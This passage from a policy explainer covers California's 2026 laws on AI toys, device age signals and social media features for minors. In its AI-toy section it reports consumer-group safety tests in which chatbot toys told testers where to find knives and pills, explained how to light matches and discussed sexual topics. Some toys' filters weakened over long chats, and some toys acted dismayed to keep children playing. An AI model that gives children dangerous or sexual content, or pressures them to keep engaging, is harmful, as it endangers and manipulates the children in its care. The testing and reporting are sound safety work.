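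Lawmakers also changed the definition of a toy. Earlier versions covered any product "designed or intended by the manufacturer" for play. The final version adds the word "physical," which excludes apps and online learning services. It also makes a product's marketing a factor in whether it counts as a toy.

The marketing test could matter a great deal because, under the final wording, a seller could not rely on a toy's age setting if its advertising was aimed at young children. In November 2026, a coalition of child-safety groups and experts found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reported that many listings promoted toys for children as young as 3 while showing an age setting of 16 to 18.

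### Tests of AI toys

The evidence behind the bill came largely from the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group that surveys toy safety every year. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) examined four toys with chatbots. Data Privacy and Security Insider identified them as FoloToy's teddy bear Kumma, Curio's stuffed rocket Grok, and two robots, Miko 3 and Robot MINI.

Kumma, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o model, had some of the weakest safeguards. According to the Assembly committee, it reliably told researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. When they asked how to light a match, it said matches were for grown-ups but then explained the steps.

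The researchers also tested sexual topics. When one said that "kink" was a way some people showed they cared about each other on a date, Kumma replied with advice about communication, trust and consent. When asked about different styles of kink, Kumma described several, including restraint and role-play, and asked which would be the most fun to explore. The National (2025) reported that some of the bear's sexually explicit conversations lasted more than ten minutes.

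Adults wrote these prompts, and few three-year-olds would ask about kink, though a curious child might well ask about knives or matches. The tests show what a toy can be led to say, but not how often children hear it. The sexual conversations are still worrying because Kumma introduced ideas that the researchers had not mentioned.

Other toys besides Kumma had problems. CALPIRG, the California partner of the PIRG fund, wrote to the Senate committee that all three toys tested would tell a child where to find dangerous objects. It also reported that the toys had few or no parental controls and could record children's voices and collect other sensitive data, including through facial recognition. Some toys acted dismayed when a user said it was time to leave, which could make it harder for a child to stop playing.

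Toy makers can easily build on AI models designed for adults. Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* described a March 2026 PIRG report that found more than 20 toys running on OpenAI's technology. PIRG also built simulated teddy-bear chatbots on three major AI platforms, in under 15 minutes and with little vetting. OpenAI does not allow children under 13 to use ChatGPT, yet companies had put its models in toys for much younger children.

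PIRG tested seven toys for its 2026 report, with mixed results. The $120 GoLabs AI Panda gave a ten-point list of places to look for knives and explained how to light a match. The Alilo Smart AI Bunny, marketed for children as young as 3, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year in a row and suggested where to find bleach and batteries. Both toys' safety filters became less reliable as conversations went on, so a short test before sale could easily miss the problem.

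Kumma had improved and now cut off inappropriate conversations, even in longer chats. Two other toys, the Curio rocket and Ropet's robotic pet, raised privacy concerns because they picked up any conversation around them whenever they were on. Ropet's toy also photographed a researcher without warning, even in a "Minor Mode" that its maker claimed would prevent this.

### How companies responded

FoloToy suspended sales of all its products after the 2025 report, and OpenAI suspended the company's access to its models. According to NBC News' *AI kids' toys talk about sex*, a bear with updated safeguards was soon back on sale. The bear's results in 2026 suggest that the changes helped. Alilo promised a "rigorous and detailed review" in December 2025, but PIRG concluded the following year that it had not done enough.

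Mattel, which had announced a partnership with OpenAI, had not released an AI toy by December 2025. The next month, the Office of Senator Steve Padilla (2026) wrote to both companies, asking them to clarify their plans and their commitments to child safety.

Retailers acted more forcefully in late 2026. In *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*, Belsky (2026) reported that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had pulled the toys PIRG flagged. On November 23, the coalition asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys for children under 16 until independent tests showed they were safe. NBC News had also found that a plush cat from Contixo could easily be prompted to describe historical atrocities, including gang rape, in graphic detail.

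By early December, Amazon had removed most AI toys aimed at children, including products from Miko, Curio, Ropet, GoLabs, Alilo and Contixo, but had missed a few, according to the advocacy group Fairplay (Giella, 2026, *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*). eBay had not followed Amazon's example (Tangermann, 2026, *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents*).

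Amazon now requires brands to get approval before they sell AI toys and to meet extra safety and privacy rules. A toy could pass these checks and still be illegal to sell in California.

### Why a ban instead of safety standards?

Padilla argued that safety rules for this technology were at an early stage and needed time to catch up. Children Now, the advocacy group that sponsored the bill, said a pause would let policymakers and experts develop standards. The American Academy of Pediatrics in California was more concerned that young children could become emotionally dependent on a toy without understanding that it was not a person.

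There is little direct evidence about that risk. The Assembly committee's analysis describes the deaths of teenagers who used chatbots, but no case of a child injured by an AI toy. The pediatricians cited surveys of how young people use AI companions, and Children Now relied partly on studies of children using voice assistants. Nobody yet knows how several years with a talking toy would affect a small child. That uncertainty is a reasonable argument for caution, especially since the tests showed that some products did not meet even basic safety expectations.

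The Reason Foundation, a think tank, argued for standards instead of a ban in its testimony, *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026). California's other toy rules identify specific hazards and hold manufacturers responsible for avoiding them. SB 867 treats a toy with strong filters and parental controls the same as one with none, which the foundation said gives companies less reason to compete on safety. It also thought the ban would expire without bringing lawmakers any closer to a solution.

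The argument about incentives has some merit. FoloToy improved its bear while it could still sell it, and such improvements will soon bring it no commercial benefit in California. However, makers can still compete on safety in other markets, and public criticism does not always lead to an adequate fix, as Alilo's case shows. The foundation's complaint that the bill would cover online learning platforms is weaker now that the final text applies only to physical products.

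The Toy Association, the main toy industry group, said in *AI in Toys* (2026) that it was developing voluntary AI guidelines with its members. It followed SB 867 but was not among the bill's registered opponents in June. The registered opponents were the California Retailers Association, which sought amendments, and the Civil Justice Association of California, which argued that the definition of a toy was too broad and that unclear rules would invite lawsuits.

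### What happens before 2031?

SB 867 does not order a study or require any agency to draft safety standards during the ban, and it sets no test that a toy could pass to return to the market early. A New York bill described by the Toy Association would at least create a committee to study the long-term effects on children.

Researchers in California can still study AI toys, because the law prohibits possessing them only with intent to sell or exchange them. The industry's voluntary guidelines could provide a starting point for standards, though lawmakers would need to check that they are strict enough. If the legislature does nothing before the ban expires, companies could sell AI toys again, subject to SB 1119's rules for children.

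## How will a service know that a user is a child?

Apps will learn a user's age mainly from the device. From January 1, 2027, the Digital Age Assurance Act requires companies that control operating systems, such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, to ask for an age when someone sets up a phone, tablet or computer. The law doesn't require anyone to check that the age is true. The companies must then send an age bracket to apps that request it. AB 1043 created this system in 2025. AB 1856, which Newsom signed on September 10, 2026, as part of the 2026 package, rewrote parts of it before it began.

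### From a birthdate to legal knowledge

The chaptered text, which GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026) reproduces, turns an answer on a setup screen into something a company legally knows.

1. During account setup, the operating system must ask for the birthdate or age of the device's primary user. The person who answers is the "account holder," defined as an adult or the parent or guardian of a child user.
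2. The system converts the answer into one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. The signal carries the bracket and leaves out the birthdate.
3. When someone downloads an app and opens it on a device, the developer must request the signal from the operating system or the app store. It does not have to ask again at every login.
4. Once the developer receives the signal, the act treats it as having "actual knowledge" of the age range of the person the signal describes, even if it ignores the signal.
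5. The developer must use the signal to comply with other laws and may not pass it on for unrelated purposes.

The fourth step matters most because several child-safety laws, including SB 243, have imposed duties only toward users a company knows are minors, which gives companies a reason not to find out. A developer that has received an "under 13" signal can no longer claim not to know that the user is a child.

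The one exception is when a developer has "clear and convincing" internal information that the user's age is different. The developer must then rely on that information, and the act treats the developer as knowing that age. The statute's examples concern ages that a parent or other account holder has supplied, such as when setting up a child's profile in a family account. Courts treat "clear and convincing" as a demanding standard of proof, so an advertising system's guess that a user is probably 15 might not meet it.

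The act defines an account holder on the assumption that an adult sets up a child's device. A 15-year-old who sets up a phone alone does not fit the definition, but the act does not require the operating system provider to find out who is doing the setup.

### Deadlines for new and existing devices

On devices set up from January 1, 2027, the operating system must "require" the account holder to enter an age. For devices set up earlier, the provider has until July 1, 2027, to offer a screen that need only "allow" the account holder to enter one. An owner who ignores that screen could leave an older tablet without an age signal, and most devices in use in 2027 will be older ones.

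Starting January 1, 2027, developers must request the signal for new downloads. For apps downloaded before then, they must request it before July 1, 2027, if the app was last updated in 2026 or later. The July deadline does not apply to apps last updated before 2026.

### What AB 1856 changed

Under the most controversial proposal, the bill would have created a parallel signal for browsers and for websites that other laws require to check ages, according to a May analysis by the Assembly Committee on Appropriations (*AB 1856*, 2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, reported in July that the legislature had dropped this plan (EFF, 2026). The final law does not require browsers to send signals to websites, although it does cover some websites that belong to app developers.

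The plan also faced a technical problem. An operating system can easily send a signal to an app on the same device, but sending it through a browser to an independent website would require a new web standard, adopted by browsers and websites worldwide. AVPA, the trade association for companies that sell age checks, made this point in *California's Digital Age Assurance Act* (2026) and doubted that such a system could work at scale by January 2027.

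The act now exempts anyone who distributes an operating system under an open-source license, meaning one that lets recipients copy, share and modify it. The exemption covers most versions of Linux, many of which volunteers maintain. Google publishes the core of Android under an open license, but the act would probably still apply to Google for phones that carry its proprietary software.

The table compares the final text with the 2025 wording in GovBuddy's *AB 1043* (2025).

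| Subject | AB 1043 (2025) | After AB 1856 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose age the signal describes | A child who is the device's primary user | The primary user, whether child or adult |
| Open-source operating systems | Covered | Exempt |
| Operating systems without account setup | Covered | Exempt |
| App stores | No express duty to obtain the signal | Must request it and pass it to developers who ask |
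| Reach of a developer's knowledge | All platforms and points of access of the app | Platforms and websites tied to the user's account |
| Developers who act in good faith | No express protection if a signal is wrong | Not liable for a wrong signal |
| Requests that no law requires | No express ban | Banned |
| Prompting users to change their age | No rule | Banned |

The 2025 definition of "user" made little sense, because it covered only children even though one of the four age brackets was for adults. The protection for developers addresses a complaint that AVPA made in June, when the act protected operating system providers and app stores from liability for wrong signals but not the developers who had to rely on those signals.

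### How the other laws use the signal

Chatbot operators that check ages under SB 1119 must start with the signal and fall back on SB 976's age rules. Social media platforms must follow the same order under AB 1709. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1709* (2026) requires a covered platform to "verify" a user's age under the Digital Age Assurance Act before providing an addictive feature, and to use SB 976's rules if it cannot. The word "verify" is misleading, since the signal may rest on an unchecked birthdate. AB 2246 also refers to the signal.

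The fallback fits AB 1709 poorly because SB 976 uses an age cutoff of 18, while AB 1709 restricts features for users under 16. A check that only separates minors from adults does not show whether a minor is 15 or 17. The platform would have to use a more precise method or treat all minors as if they were under 16.

A false adult signal can also do more harm than a missing one. A chatbot operator that receives no signal has to check the user's age another way or apply the child settings, but an operator that receives an adult signal usually doesn't have to do either.

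### The Attorney General's unfinished rules

SB 976 requires platforms to "reasonably determine" that a user is not a minor before showing an addictive feed without a parent's consent. It directs the Attorney General to adopt regulations on how to do this by January 1, 2027. The California Department of Justice's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) opened the process on May 15, and the public could comment until June 30.

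The regulations were still not final in late November. The California Department of Justice was reviewing comments, according to its *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)* (2026). The Office of Administrative Law, which checks state regulations, then has 30 working days to review them. If it used all 30, the rules would miss the deadline. Substantial changes to the draft would also require at least 15 more days of public comment. The statutory duty begins on January 1 either way, so platforms may at first have to judge for themselves what counts as reasonable.

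The California Department of Justice's draft *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act Regulations* would let platforms choose how they check ages but require measurable accuracy. Each platform would have to publish a report on how it checks ages and how often it misclassifies minors. It could not treat an inconclusive result as proof that someone is an adult, and it would have to let users appeal. A platform that identified a user as a minor on its app would also have to treat that user as a minor on its website. The department estimates that age checks would cost operators with the most users an average of about $83,000 in the first year.

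Under the draft, a platform may not rely on a user's own statement that they are an adult. The California Department of Justice's *Initial Statement of Reasons* explains that minors can easily make false declarations, and cites studies showing that millions of children under 13 use services whose terms exclude them. Yet the draft accepts a device's signal that a user is an adult as actual knowledge, even though that signal may come from a false birthdate the child entered on a different screen. The legislature largely forced this result by giving the signal its legal effect.

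The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, pointed out that SB 976 lets companies use age data to comply with "another applicable law," while the draft rules allow its use only for SB 976 itself. Companies might then have to repeat age checks for other laws. SB 1119 and AB 1709 both rely on SB 976's age determinations, so the final rules would work better if they restored the statute's wording.

### A 12-year-old on a parent's tablet

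Suppose a mother sets up a new tablet in 2027 and enters her own birthdate. Her 12-year-old son borrows it and opens a chatbot app.

The app requests the signal and receives "18 and over." The act treats the developer as knowing the age range of the tablet's primary user, who is the mother. Unless the developer has clear and convincing information about the boy, it can give him the adult version of the chatbot, without SB 1119's time limits or restrictions on memory.

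The Digital Age Assurance Act does not impose liability when someone other than the primary user uses a shared device. This rule limits liability only under that act, so a court could still have to decide whether the operator had met its separate duties under SB 1119. If a child is the device's primary user but his mother entered her own age by mistake, the age signal is wrong, and the developer can rely on the act's good-faith protection instead.

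If the mother has created a profile for her son within the chatbot service and entered his age, the developer must use that age despite the adult signal. A remark in a chat is harder to classify. "I'm 12" could be a joke or a line from a story, but repeated references to a seventh-grade teacher and a thirteenth birthday would be stronger evidence. SB 1119 also requires operators that admit children to publish a general description of how they identify likely children and what they do next, which suggests that lawmakers expected operators to consider more than the signal.

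Next, the boy opens the chatbot's website in the tablet's browser. If he logs in to his mother's account, what the developer knows from the app carries over, and the website can treat him as an adult too. If he can chat without logging in, the site receives no signal from the browser and has no practical way to connect him to the app. The operator then has to check his age under SB 976's rules or give him the child settings. He could therefore get more protection as an anonymous visitor than he did in the app.

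| What the boy uses | What the developer receives | Treated as knowing that he is a child? |
|---|---|---|
| The app, on a tablet set up with his mother's age | "18 and over" | No |
| The same app, through a profile that states his age | "18 and over" and the age in the profile | Yes |
| The website, logged in to his mother's account | The app's adult signal carries over | No |
| The website, without logging in | No signal | No, but the operator must check his age or use the child settings |
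| The app, on a tablet set up with his age | "Under 13" | Yes |
| The website, logged in to the account he uses in that app | The app's child signal carries over | Yes |

A chatbot that exists only as a website, with no app, is in the same position as the website without a login.

The simplest remedy is for the mother to give her son his own device or account with his real age. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856* (2026) describes the system as a way for parents to configure devices that children mainly use. The system helps families who share one tablet much less, unless the operating system provides separate accounts and the family uses them.

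### False birthdates

Some children will not need to borrow anything to give a false age. AVPA described how a 15-year-old can buy a phone with cash, activate it with a prepaid SIM card and create an Apple or Google account with any birthdate. A child can still choose any birthdate if a parent pays the phone bill, because the phone company's records are separate from the account on the device. Even on a phone that a parent has set up correctly, a child may be able to add another account with a different age.

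An adult who wants to contact children could also set up a device with a child's birthdate, and services would then receive a signal that the user was a minor. A platform that used the signal to decide who could enter a space for children would therefore need other safeguards.

AVPA's members sell age checks, so they benefit if the signal is judged inadequate. But the statute does not in fact require anyone to verify the birthdate. The signal should still work fairly well for young children whose parents set up their devices, because one correct entry then applies to every app that requests the signal. It will probably work worst for teenagers who buy or reset their own phones.

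AVPA also warned that the act may discourage companies from trying to identify children. A company that analyzes users' behavior is more likely to find clear and convincing information that a user is a child, and it can then no longer rely on a signal that the user is an adult. AB 1856 did not remove this incentive to look less closely.

### How accurate are the alternatives?

A service with no usable signal can choose among several methods. The table shows how the Attorney General's draft would treat each one under SB 976.

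| Method | What it relies on | Main weaknesses | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | A birthdate or a ticked box | A child can lie | Not sufficient, except through the device signal |
| Face-based age estimation | An image of the user's face | Errors near the age limit, fake images, uneven accuracy across groups | Allowed with safeguards |
| Behavioral prediction | Online activity and other data about the user | Little to go on for a new user, and it involves tracking | Allowed |
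| Identity check | A government document or record | Some people lack documents, and others may use borrowed or forged ones | Allowed as an option, but never required |
| Cryptographic proof | Age data that someone has already verified | Depends on the earlier check | Allowed |

Checking an identity document should be the most accurate method if the document is genuine and belongs to the user, because it gives an exact birthdate. Face estimation and behavioral prediction produce only probabilities. They can easily distinguish most 8-year-olds from adults, but a 17-year-old may look and behave much like an 18-year-old.

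The draft illustrates this with sample figures for the share of minors that a method might wrongly classify as adults: 0.1% for children up to age 7, 1% for ages 8 to 13, 2% for ages 14 and 15, 8% at age 16, and 15% at age 17. These are examples of what a platform could report, not test results or legal limits.

The figures would look different for AB 1709, where the age limit is 16. A 15-year-old is more than two years below 18 but less than a year below 16, so a method that rarely mistakes 15-year-olds for adults could still mistake many of them for 16-year-olds.

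The sample figures also leave out adults whom a method wrongly classifies as minors. A platform could miss fewer children by asking more people who look young for further proof, but more adults would then have to go through another check. The draft mentions a fuller format that counts both kinds of error but does not require platforms to use it. Requiring it would make their reports much easier to compare.

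Age checks may also be less accurate for some demographic groups than for others. In comments on the planned rules, EFF (2025) argued that age-assurance technology is inaccurate and discriminates by race. According to EFF, a Guardian analysis of trial data showed that age checks placed the greatest burden on already marginalized communities. The draft requires companies to reduce known differences in error rates between demographic groups, but it does not set a maximum difference.

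### Privacy and free speech

EFF withdrew its opposition to AB 1856 after the summer amendments, but it still considers the underlying act unconstitutional. It accepts that the act does not require age verification, but worries that the threat of penalties will push operating system providers and app stores to verify ages anyway, with more identity checks and face scans. In its May letter, EFF (2026) argued that no method is both fully accurate and protective of privacy, and that making people identify themselves discourages anonymous speech, which the First Amendment protects and people who fear retaliation may depend on.

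The argument about penalties seems weaker for the signal than for the fallback. A provider that makes a good-faith effort is not liable for a wrong signal, and the act requires no information beyond what the signal needs. SB 976's rules create more pressure because they require measurable accuracy and do not accept self-declaration. A website that receives no signal may have to ask adults for a face scan or similar evidence before showing them a personalized feed.

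Supporters of the act reply that a shared signal reduces the data people have to hand over. With such a signal, an adult does not have to give every app a passport or a face scan. The California Legislature's *AB 1043* (2025) presented the signal as a single age indicator that developers could use to comply with other California laws. Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety* connected this approach to the security risks of age checks on individual services, citing a data breach at the chat platform Discord.

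Reason Foundation's *Examining California's Digital Age Assurance Act* also welcomed the model as better for privacy than earlier approaches. But the foundation's *California's Digital Age Assurance Act should make age disclosure voluntary* proposed letting account holders decide whether to enter an age and whether the device could share it. The legislature did not adopt this for new devices. A voluntary signal would better protect adults who want to reveal nothing, but a teenager who controlled the account could switch it off.

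Privacy groups disagree about SB 976. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) has supported the law since it passed and has filed briefs on the Attorney General's side throughout the litigation. Under the draft rules, companies could collect only the data they need for an age check, could not use it for other purposes, and would have to delete it immediately afterward. These limits would reduce the damage from a breach, though users would have to trust companies to follow them.

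The act does not block any content or service. The laws that use the signal determine what a child loses access to, so the free-speech case against the act is stronger when the signal leads to a restricted feed than when it only turns off targeted advertising. The Ninth Circuit has not yet decided whether SB 976's age checks are constitutional. According to Ungovr's *California* (2026), the court found a challenge to them premature in 2025 because the checks would not begin until 2027.

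## What must social media and other online services change for children?

From January 1, 2027, AB 1709 requires social media companies either to remove personalized feeds and autoplay for users under 16 or to keep those users off their services. SB 976 allows users aged 16 and 17 to have a personalized feed only with a parent's consent. AB 2246 covers many more services, including games and music apps, and limits what they may do with the personal data of anyone under 18.

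### Which platforms AB 1709 covers

AB 1709, by Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal, applies to any website, online service or app that offers an addictive feature as a "significant part" of its service. The enacted text, which CalMatters reproduces in its legislative database, counts autoplay as an addictive feature, so the law covers more than the services with an addictive feed that Orrick describes. A streaming service that automatically plays one studio-made episode after another could be covered, even though it shows no posts from other users.

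The statute excludes only services whose users interact solely through commercial transactions or consumer reviews, and services that run a feed mainly for cloud storage. It has no exemption for messaging apps, but private messages do not count as an addictive feed, so an app that offers only private messaging is not covered. If the app added a large section of recommended videos, it would probably become a covered platform.

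The definition of a covered platform has no minimum size, so a small forum with personalized recommendations has the same duties as Instagram. A court must, however, consider a platform's size when it sets a penalty. The Attorney General can change the definition by regulation if that is necessary to reach services that offer addictive features to children under 16.

### What counts as an addictive feature

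The statute names addictive feeds and autoplay, but not infinite scroll, which keeps loading new posts as a user moves down the page. The chaptered text mentions infinite scroll only in the findings, where the legislature explains why it acted. News reports often say otherwise. For example, *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court* (Lecher, 2026) listed infinite scroll among the features in the law's definition.

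The confusion may come from an earlier draft. In April, the definition listed notifications and endless scroll as examples, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but lawmakers later removed both. The Attorney General could restore them by regulation. He had not added any features by the time Meta sued to block the law on November 4, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Sues California Attorney General Bonta Over AB 1709 Ban* (2026), which summarizes the company's complaint.

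The ban on personalized feeds has seven exceptions, which determine what a platform can still show a child.

A chronological feed can satisfy the law if its videos do not autoplay. A child who follows a musician has "expressly and unambiguously" requested that musician's posts, so the platform may show them in the order they were posted. The exception no longer applies if the platform reorders them based on what the child has watched.

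| What the platform shows a user under 16 | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| Posts from followed accounts, newest first, with videos that play when tapped | Yes |
| The same posts, ranked by the user's viewing history | No |
| The same posts, newest first, with videos that start automatically | No |
| A list of popular videos that is identical for every visitor, without autoplay | Yes |
| Results for a search term that the platform does not keep linked to the user | Yes |
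| The next video in a creator's series, if the user presses play | Yes |
| An endlessly scrolling version of any permitted list | Yes, unless the Attorney General adds infinite scroll |

The statute does not define autoplay. The word clearly covers a new video that starts when the last one ends and probably covers clips that start as a user scrolls to them.

Companies may also dispute the meaning of the definition's opening words, which describe addictive features as "psychologically exploitative" and intended to maximize engagement. The state will presumably say these words describe all personalized feeds and autoplay. A company could reply that they set a separate test that a feature must also pass, and that autoplay in a language course, for instance, does not meet it.

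### Remove the features or remove the users

A platform may let children under 16 have accounts if it gives them no addictive features. Otherwise, it must delete their accounts and the associated personal information. The statute sets no grace period and does not require the platform to let a child download photos or messages first.

AB 1709 has no exception for parental consent, so a parent who thinks their 15-year-old can handle recommended videos cannot switch them on.

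Deleting accounts may not be enough if a platform's public pages still show a personalized feed, because the awkwardly worded definition of a user seems to include people who open a platform without an account.

### SB 976's rules for older teenagers

SB 976 protects everyone under 18 but is less strict. It prohibits platforms from knowingly providing an addictive feed to a minor without a parent's consent (Office of Governor Newsom, *Governor Newsom signs landmark bill to protect kids from social media addiction*, 2024). Starting in January 2027, platforms must determine users' ages, and the ban will no longer be limited to users they know are minors. AB 1709 in effect removes parents' power to consent for users under 16.

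SB 976 also sets defaults that a parent can change. A minor with consent for an addictive feed gets one hour of it a day, and only the minor's connections can see his or her posts. Courts have blocked the act's limits on notifications and its rule on displaying "likes," but Orrick does not list the feed rule among the blocked provisions.

### AB 2246 and the wider internet

The original Age-Appropriate Design Code Act drew on a similar British law, as the Assembly privacy committee noted in *AB 2246 (Wicks)* (2026). Its replacement applies to businesses whose online services children under 18 are "likely" to use. It uses the definition of a business in California's general privacy law, which leaves out nonprofits and many small companies.

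A service can count as likely to attract children if it targets them, carries advertisements aimed at them, or has features known to interest them, such as games, cartoons and music. Audience figures and the company's own research also count. A general music app could fall under the law even if its owner never thought of it as a children's product. The law does not cover internet access, telecommunications, or the delivery or use of physical products.

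The final text, available from CalMatters (2026), requires these businesses to give children highly private default settings and explain their terms in language suited to the children's age. If a service lets a parent or anyone else track a child, it must give the child an obvious signal during the tracking.

A business may not collect, sell, share or keep a child's personal information unless the service needs it or a listed exception applies. It generally may not use the information for a new purpose, and it may not use manipulative design to get children to reveal more than necessary. Precise location data is off limits by default unless the service strictly needs it, as a map app might.

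The ban on reusing data has an exception for processing that is necessary for "system improvement," a term the law does not define. This exception could weaken these limits, because a company might argue that it covers training recommendation software on children's activity.

The law also restricts profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things like a person's interests or behavior. A business may profile a child by default only if it has appropriate safeguards and the profiling is necessary either for a service the child is knowingly using or for the child's safety, privacy or education.

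### Reasonable steps and voidable contracts

Businesses must take "reasonable steps" to prevent the same four kinds of harm that chatbot operators must assess under SB 1119: physical or financial harm, severe emotional harm, serious intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. They do not have to monitor or remove other people's posts, restrict lawful speech, or rank content in any particular way.

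That leaves features such as contact from strangers, location sharing and prompts to spend money. If a game let unknown adults message children by default, for example, a prosecutor could argue that its owner had not taken reasonable steps. The statute gives no examples, so companies will have to guess how much they must do until courts or regulations clarify it.

A child can also void any contract term that the child or a parent accepted "as a result of a design feature." California already allowed minors to cancel most contracts they made themselves, so the main addition is the power to void terms a parent accepted. For example, if a mother buys her son a game subscription because the game showed her a false countdown, he could void the terms, but the statute does not let her do so.

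The law does not define "design feature." Almost every online contract depends on a button or a sign-up screen, so a literal reading would make nearly all of them voidable. A court is more likely to require evidence that the design pushed someone into accepting the contract.

### What lawmakers dropped from the 2022 act

AB 2246 removes the parts of the California Legislature's *The California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act* (2022) that federal courts found unconstitutional, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2246 (Wicks)* (2026). The table compares the two laws.

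| Subject | 2022 act | AB 2246 |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection impact assessments | Required for services children were likely to use | No requirement |
| A company's own published rules | The company had to enforce them | No such duty |
| Uses of data that harm a child's health or well-being | Banned if the company knew or had reason to know of the harm | No separate ban, but a duty to take reasonable steps against the four harms |
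| Exceptions to the data limits | A "compelling reason" that the use was in children's best interests | Specific purposes, such as safety and security |
| Contract terms | No rule | A child can void terms that resulted from a design feature |
| Maximum civil penalty per child | $2,500 if negligent, $7,500 if intentional | $5,000 if negligent, $15,000 if intentional |

The old act required companies to judge whether their uses of data were harmful to children or in their best interests. The new one replaces much of that judgment with fixed limits, which are easier to apply. However, companies no longer have to document a product's risks before releasing it, so prosecutors may have less evidence of what a company knew.

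Of the other bills identified in the package, only AB 2 comes close to adding a general design duty, because it makes platforms liable for injuries to children caused by a lack of ordinary care.

### Two teenagers on one video app

Suppose a video app opens with recommended clips that play automatically. A 14-year-old boy and his 17-year-old sister both use it, and their phones send the correct age signals.

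The app must either delete the boy's account or turn off autoplay and stop showing him recommendations based on his viewing history. If it keeps his account, he can still search for videos, follow creators and watch their clips in chronological order by tapping each one.

His sister can have the recommended feed if a parent consents. Without consent, she too can follow creators, but their clips cannot start automatically. SB 976 uses the same definition of an addictive feed, so autoplay would make this feed count as addictive. The app could still autoplay a list of the week's most popular clips for her, because that list does not depend on who she is, but it could not do so for her brother.

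| | The 14-year-old | The 17-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized feed | Banned, even if a parent agrees (AB 1709) | Allowed with a parent's consent (SB 976) |
| Autoplay | Banned (AB 1709) | Allowed, except where it turns a feed into an addictive one without a parent's consent (SB 976) |
| Account | The app may keep it without addictive features or delete it (AB 1709) | No duty to delete it |
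| Daily health warning | Required (AB 56) | Probably required (AB 56) |
| Data limits and voidable contract terms | Apply (AB 2246) | Apply (AB 2246) |

Recommending videos to the 17-year-old based on her viewing history is a form of profiling. If the app profiles her by default, it must meet AB 2246's conditions even if a parent has consented.

### Is AB 1709 a ban?

An earlier version of AB 1709 would have barred children under 16 from having accounts on platforms with addictive feeds. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1709 (Lowenthal)* described this as "following the lead of Australia." Lawmakers later allowed accounts without addictive features, but the final law's findings kept some of the old language, including a defense of a "minimum age requirement for social media use."

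The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argued that the amendment changed little. Its *Amending AB 1709 Doesn’t Fix It* (July 2026) called the bill "still a ban on social media access for youth under 16." A platform could keep these users only by removing its feeds, autoplay and anything else the Attorney General might add. When the bill reached Newsom, EFF urged him to veto it and warned, according to CalMatters, that the law would cut young people off from "essential information and experiences." EFF also thought the bill threatened the privacy and free speech of all Californians.

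The legislators who wrote the bill said it was necessary to address a mental health crisis among teenagers and would force companies to act. In *Lowenthal Introduces Assembly Bill 1709 to Ensure Stronger Protections for Children Online*, Lowenthal's office had presented the bill as a way to make platforms' designs suitable for children. The legislators' most direct answer to EFF is in the statute, which expressly lets platforms keep users under 16 if they remove the features.

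That is a substantial difference, since these users could still post, search, follow people and send messages. It seems to have mattered to at least one privacy group, EPIC. In a June letter, EPIC (2026) said it would support the bill only if lawmakers amended it, and stressed that users have a First Amendment right to almost all the information on platforms. It later applauded Newsom for signing the final version, which the Senate had passed 39 to 0, according to Common Sense Media (2026), a co-sponsor of the bill.

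EFF's argument is stronger for apps built around recommending content from strangers, where a new user who follows nobody would see an empty screen or a generic list. The law also lets each company decide whether younger users can stay. A cautious company might shut them out, because a knowing violation carries penalties of up to $50,000 per affected minor.

However, SB 976 already requires platforms to offer a version without an addictive feed if they want to keep older teenagers whose parents do not consent to one. Extending that version to younger teenagers should cost relatively little, so large platforms will probably keep these younger users, though smaller platforms may not.

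Google, which has sued to block the law along with Meta and TikTok, argues that the law would frustrate YouTube's efforts to give users under 16 "safe, responsible, and enriching experiences," Lecher reported. The law does allow a platform to use signals that a user is a minor to select videos suitable for minors as a group. But the platform may not tailor the selection to what a particular child has watched, even to make it safer.

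### Evidence on feeds, autoplay and age limits

The legislature's findings cite companies' internal documents, brain-imaging research, and studies that link "problematic" social media use to anxiety, depression and poor sleep. These links do not show how much of the harm social media causes, because unhappiness may also lead teenagers to spend more time online. Studies of problematic use are also weak evidence about the average user.

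The findings go further, stating that experts have concluded that social media harms adolescents' mental health at the population level. Experts disagree on this. A committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded in *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2023) that the research did not support a claim of harm at that scale, though it recognized that some young people could be harmed.

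Experiments offer better evidence on the features. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) randomly gave some adult Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months in 2020. Those users spent much less time on the platforms but saw more political and untrustworthy content, so a chronological feed is not necessarily healthier.

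Autoplay has a similar effect on viewing time. In *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors* (Schaffner et al., 2025), which involved 76 Netflix users, those who had to turn autoplay off watched less per day and had shorter sessions. The study was small, and neither experiment involved children, but together they suggest that AB 1709 could reduce the time teenagers spend on the platforms. Teenagers still might not feel or sleep better, especially if they spent that time on another app.

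Australia has gone further than California. Since December 10, 2025, it has required major platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent children under 16 from having accounts, regardless of the kind of feed they would see. In January 2026, Australia's online safety regulator reported that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That is nearly two accounts for every Australian aged 8 to 15, so many children must have had several, and some were probably unused.

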